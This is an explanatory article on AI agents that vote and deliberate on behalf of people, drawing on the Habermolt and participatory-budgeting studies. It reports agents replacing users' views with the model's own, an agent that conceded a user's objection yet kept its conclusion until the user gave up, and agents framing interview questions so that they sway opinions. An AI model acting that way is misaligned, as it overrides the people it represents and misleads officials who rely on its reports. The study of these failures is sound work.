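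The collective results matched those of human voters much more closely than the individual ballots did, especially under the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among voters and spends each person's share only on projects that person supported. Under equal shares and a similar rule, agreement with the human result averaged 69.9%. Agreement was considerably lower when the city funded the most popular projects until the money ran out.

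Majumdar and colleagues take this as evidence that fair voting rules are resilient to AI errors. The outcome is resilient, but this does not mean that the agents represented their voters. Cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares, so many of them win regardless of who votes. When the researchers removed 80% of the human voters, 84% of the winning projects still won. Since the outcome changes so little when voters are missing, many of their agents' mistakes will not show up in it either.

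They also tested whether agents could stand in for people who were likely to abstain because of low political engagement, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions. With C₀ as the agreement with the full result when these people are missing, and C₁ as the agreement when agents vote for them, the share of the loss that the agents recover is

(C₁ − C₀) / (1 − C₀)

For example, an increase from 70% to 85% recovers half of the loss. Agents for 94 of 126 voters with low engagement recovered up to 50% more than agents for randomly chosen voters. But all of these people had voted, and the researchers used survey answers to guess who might have stayed away. Real abstainers may have different opinions, and some abstain on purpose.

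### Habermolt

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied delegation on Habermolt, a public website that gives each user an agent to interview them and keep notes on their views. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through open discussions and joins those where its notes seem sufficient. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a consensus statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. A voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons then picks the winning statement. Users can also send their agent to a particular discussion, which starts an interview on that topic. By the time of the study, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

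The researchers compared opinions within the same discussion by cosine similarity, with higher scores for closer texts. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the phrase "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions about as similar as those of the site's own agents (0.747).

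Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. If anything, opinions from longer profiles were slightly more alike (the correlation between profile length and an opinion's similarity to the others was 0.15). A long profile may contain nothing about the topic, in which case the model can give its usual answer.

These results suggest that the agents were replacing users' views with the model's, but the evidence is indirect. Habermolt's users may really agree on many things. Every agent also had instructions to begin with a clear claim and avoid hedging, which makes their texts more alike even when the users' views differ. The figure for topic interviews comes from 33 opinions, and users who completed an interview may have had more unusual views than the rest.

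Low similarity between agents' opinions would not prove that each agent represents its user. Shuffling the residents' true answers among them would keep the answers just as varied but assign many residents the wrong answer. A direct test would be to have Habermolt's users write or choose an opinion before seeing their agent's, then check whether each agent's opinion is closer to its own user's than to other users'.

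Low and colleagues also studied systems that combine opinions into one statement. They wanted each statement to be representative, so that participants would recognise it as their own, and actionable, so that an official could draft a policy from it. "The street should be safe and pleasant for everyone" might satisfy nearly all the residents, but the council could not draft a policy from it. The council could draft one from "Close the street to cars from May, except for drivers with disabilities", but hundreds of residents would object.

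The study compared ten ways of producing a statement in ten deliberations, with two language models as judges. To measure representativeness, each judge compared the statement with a baseline statement from a single model call and chose which better suited each agent's profile and opinion. The score is the share of comparisons won, which is 0.50 for the baseline by definition. Actionability is scored from 1 to 5.

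| Method | Representative (GPT-5.4 mini) | Representative (Claude Haiku 4.5) | Actionable (GPT-5.4 mini) | Actionable (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single model call that asks for specifics | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Habermolt's own method | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Both judges rated the statements from Habermolt's method as the most representative, while asking for specifics produced the most actionable statements. Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability conflict, but the size of the conflict depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 mini rated the specific statements as far less representative than Habermolt's, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them as almost equally representative. No users judged the statements, so it is unclear which judge was closer to users' opinions.

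### Consent, correction and changes of mind

Even an agent that predicts its user perfectly may have no right to act for them. Low and Duys acknowledge in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that learning what someone would prefer falls well short of having a mandate to act for them. The participants in the interview study agreed to academic simulations of themselves, and for 25 years after the study they can ask the researchers to delete their data. According to Stanford HAI, they can also check a log to see how researchers use their agents. None of this would allow an agent to vote on their behalf. The retired woman might let her assistant draft a comment but not submit it, or let it vote on bus routes but not on the street.

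Habermolt lets users inspect and change everything their agent writes, including its notes. But of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked at what their agent wrote. Low and Duys think that people do not bother to check when a discussion has no real consequences. People might check more if a vote were binding, but this has not been tested on the site.

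A right to correct mistakes protects the result only if enough people use it. In the street vote, the assistants misreport 108 supporters and 23 opponents. If 9% of each group corrected their votes, about the same share as on Habermolt, recorded support would rise only from 45.5% to about 46%. For the closure to pass, more than 53% of the misreported residents would have to correct their votes. Requiring each resident's approval before the assistant votes would be safer for a close or important decision.

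The site also sends users a weekly email about the action most likely to misrepresent them. A language model picks the action by comparing what the agent did with the agent's notes on the user. This can catch an opinion that contradicts the notes, but not an error in the notes themselves. If the agent has wrongly recorded that the woman drives, a vote against the closure will look consistent with its notes.

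When users asked for changes, they often objected to how strongly the agent had put something. One had "essential" changed to "supporting", and another had "always" changed to "generally". Others wanted to add a second consideration or use simpler language. A test that only checked which side an agent took would miss most of these complaints. The evidence is thin because there were only 12 exchanges between users and agents, and about half of the requests followed an email that pointed users to risky opinions.

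Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with a saved revision, and in two of those the user had added substantial text by hand. In one of the three failures, a user objected to an argument for world government, citing the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up. Testers should therefore evaluate correction separately, checking whether the new version says what the user meant and whether later opinions reflect the change.

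On Habermolt, correcting an agent's notes affects its future opinions but not those it has already given on similar topics. The more discussions an agent has joined, the more old opinions its user has to find and fix. Low and colleagues suggest dividing the notes into separate items and recording which opinions each one influenced. If the woman corrected the item stating that she drives, the system could list every vote and comment that relied on it.

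A revision can also mean that the user has changed their mind, in which case an agent that accurately reported their earlier view made no mistake. Habermolt does not record the reason for a revision, and Low and colleagues suggest that the site ask users whether the agent was wrong or they have changed their mind. A tester should also note when each person answered. In the interview study, the most accurate agents matched 72.8% of people's first answers but only 70.7% of the same people's answers two weeks later.

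An agent may change a user's opinion by how it asks about it. Low and Duys give the example of a parent whose agent asks about a ban on social media for children under 15. A question about children's mental health may lead the parent to support the ban, while a question about whether the state should decide what teenagers do online may lead the same parent to oppose it. The agent could then report the parent's answer accurately and still have influenced it. A developer can measure this effect by randomly assigning users to differently worded interviews and comparing their opinions afterwards. If the wording changes whether many people support a policy, the agent should show its user both questions before it votes.
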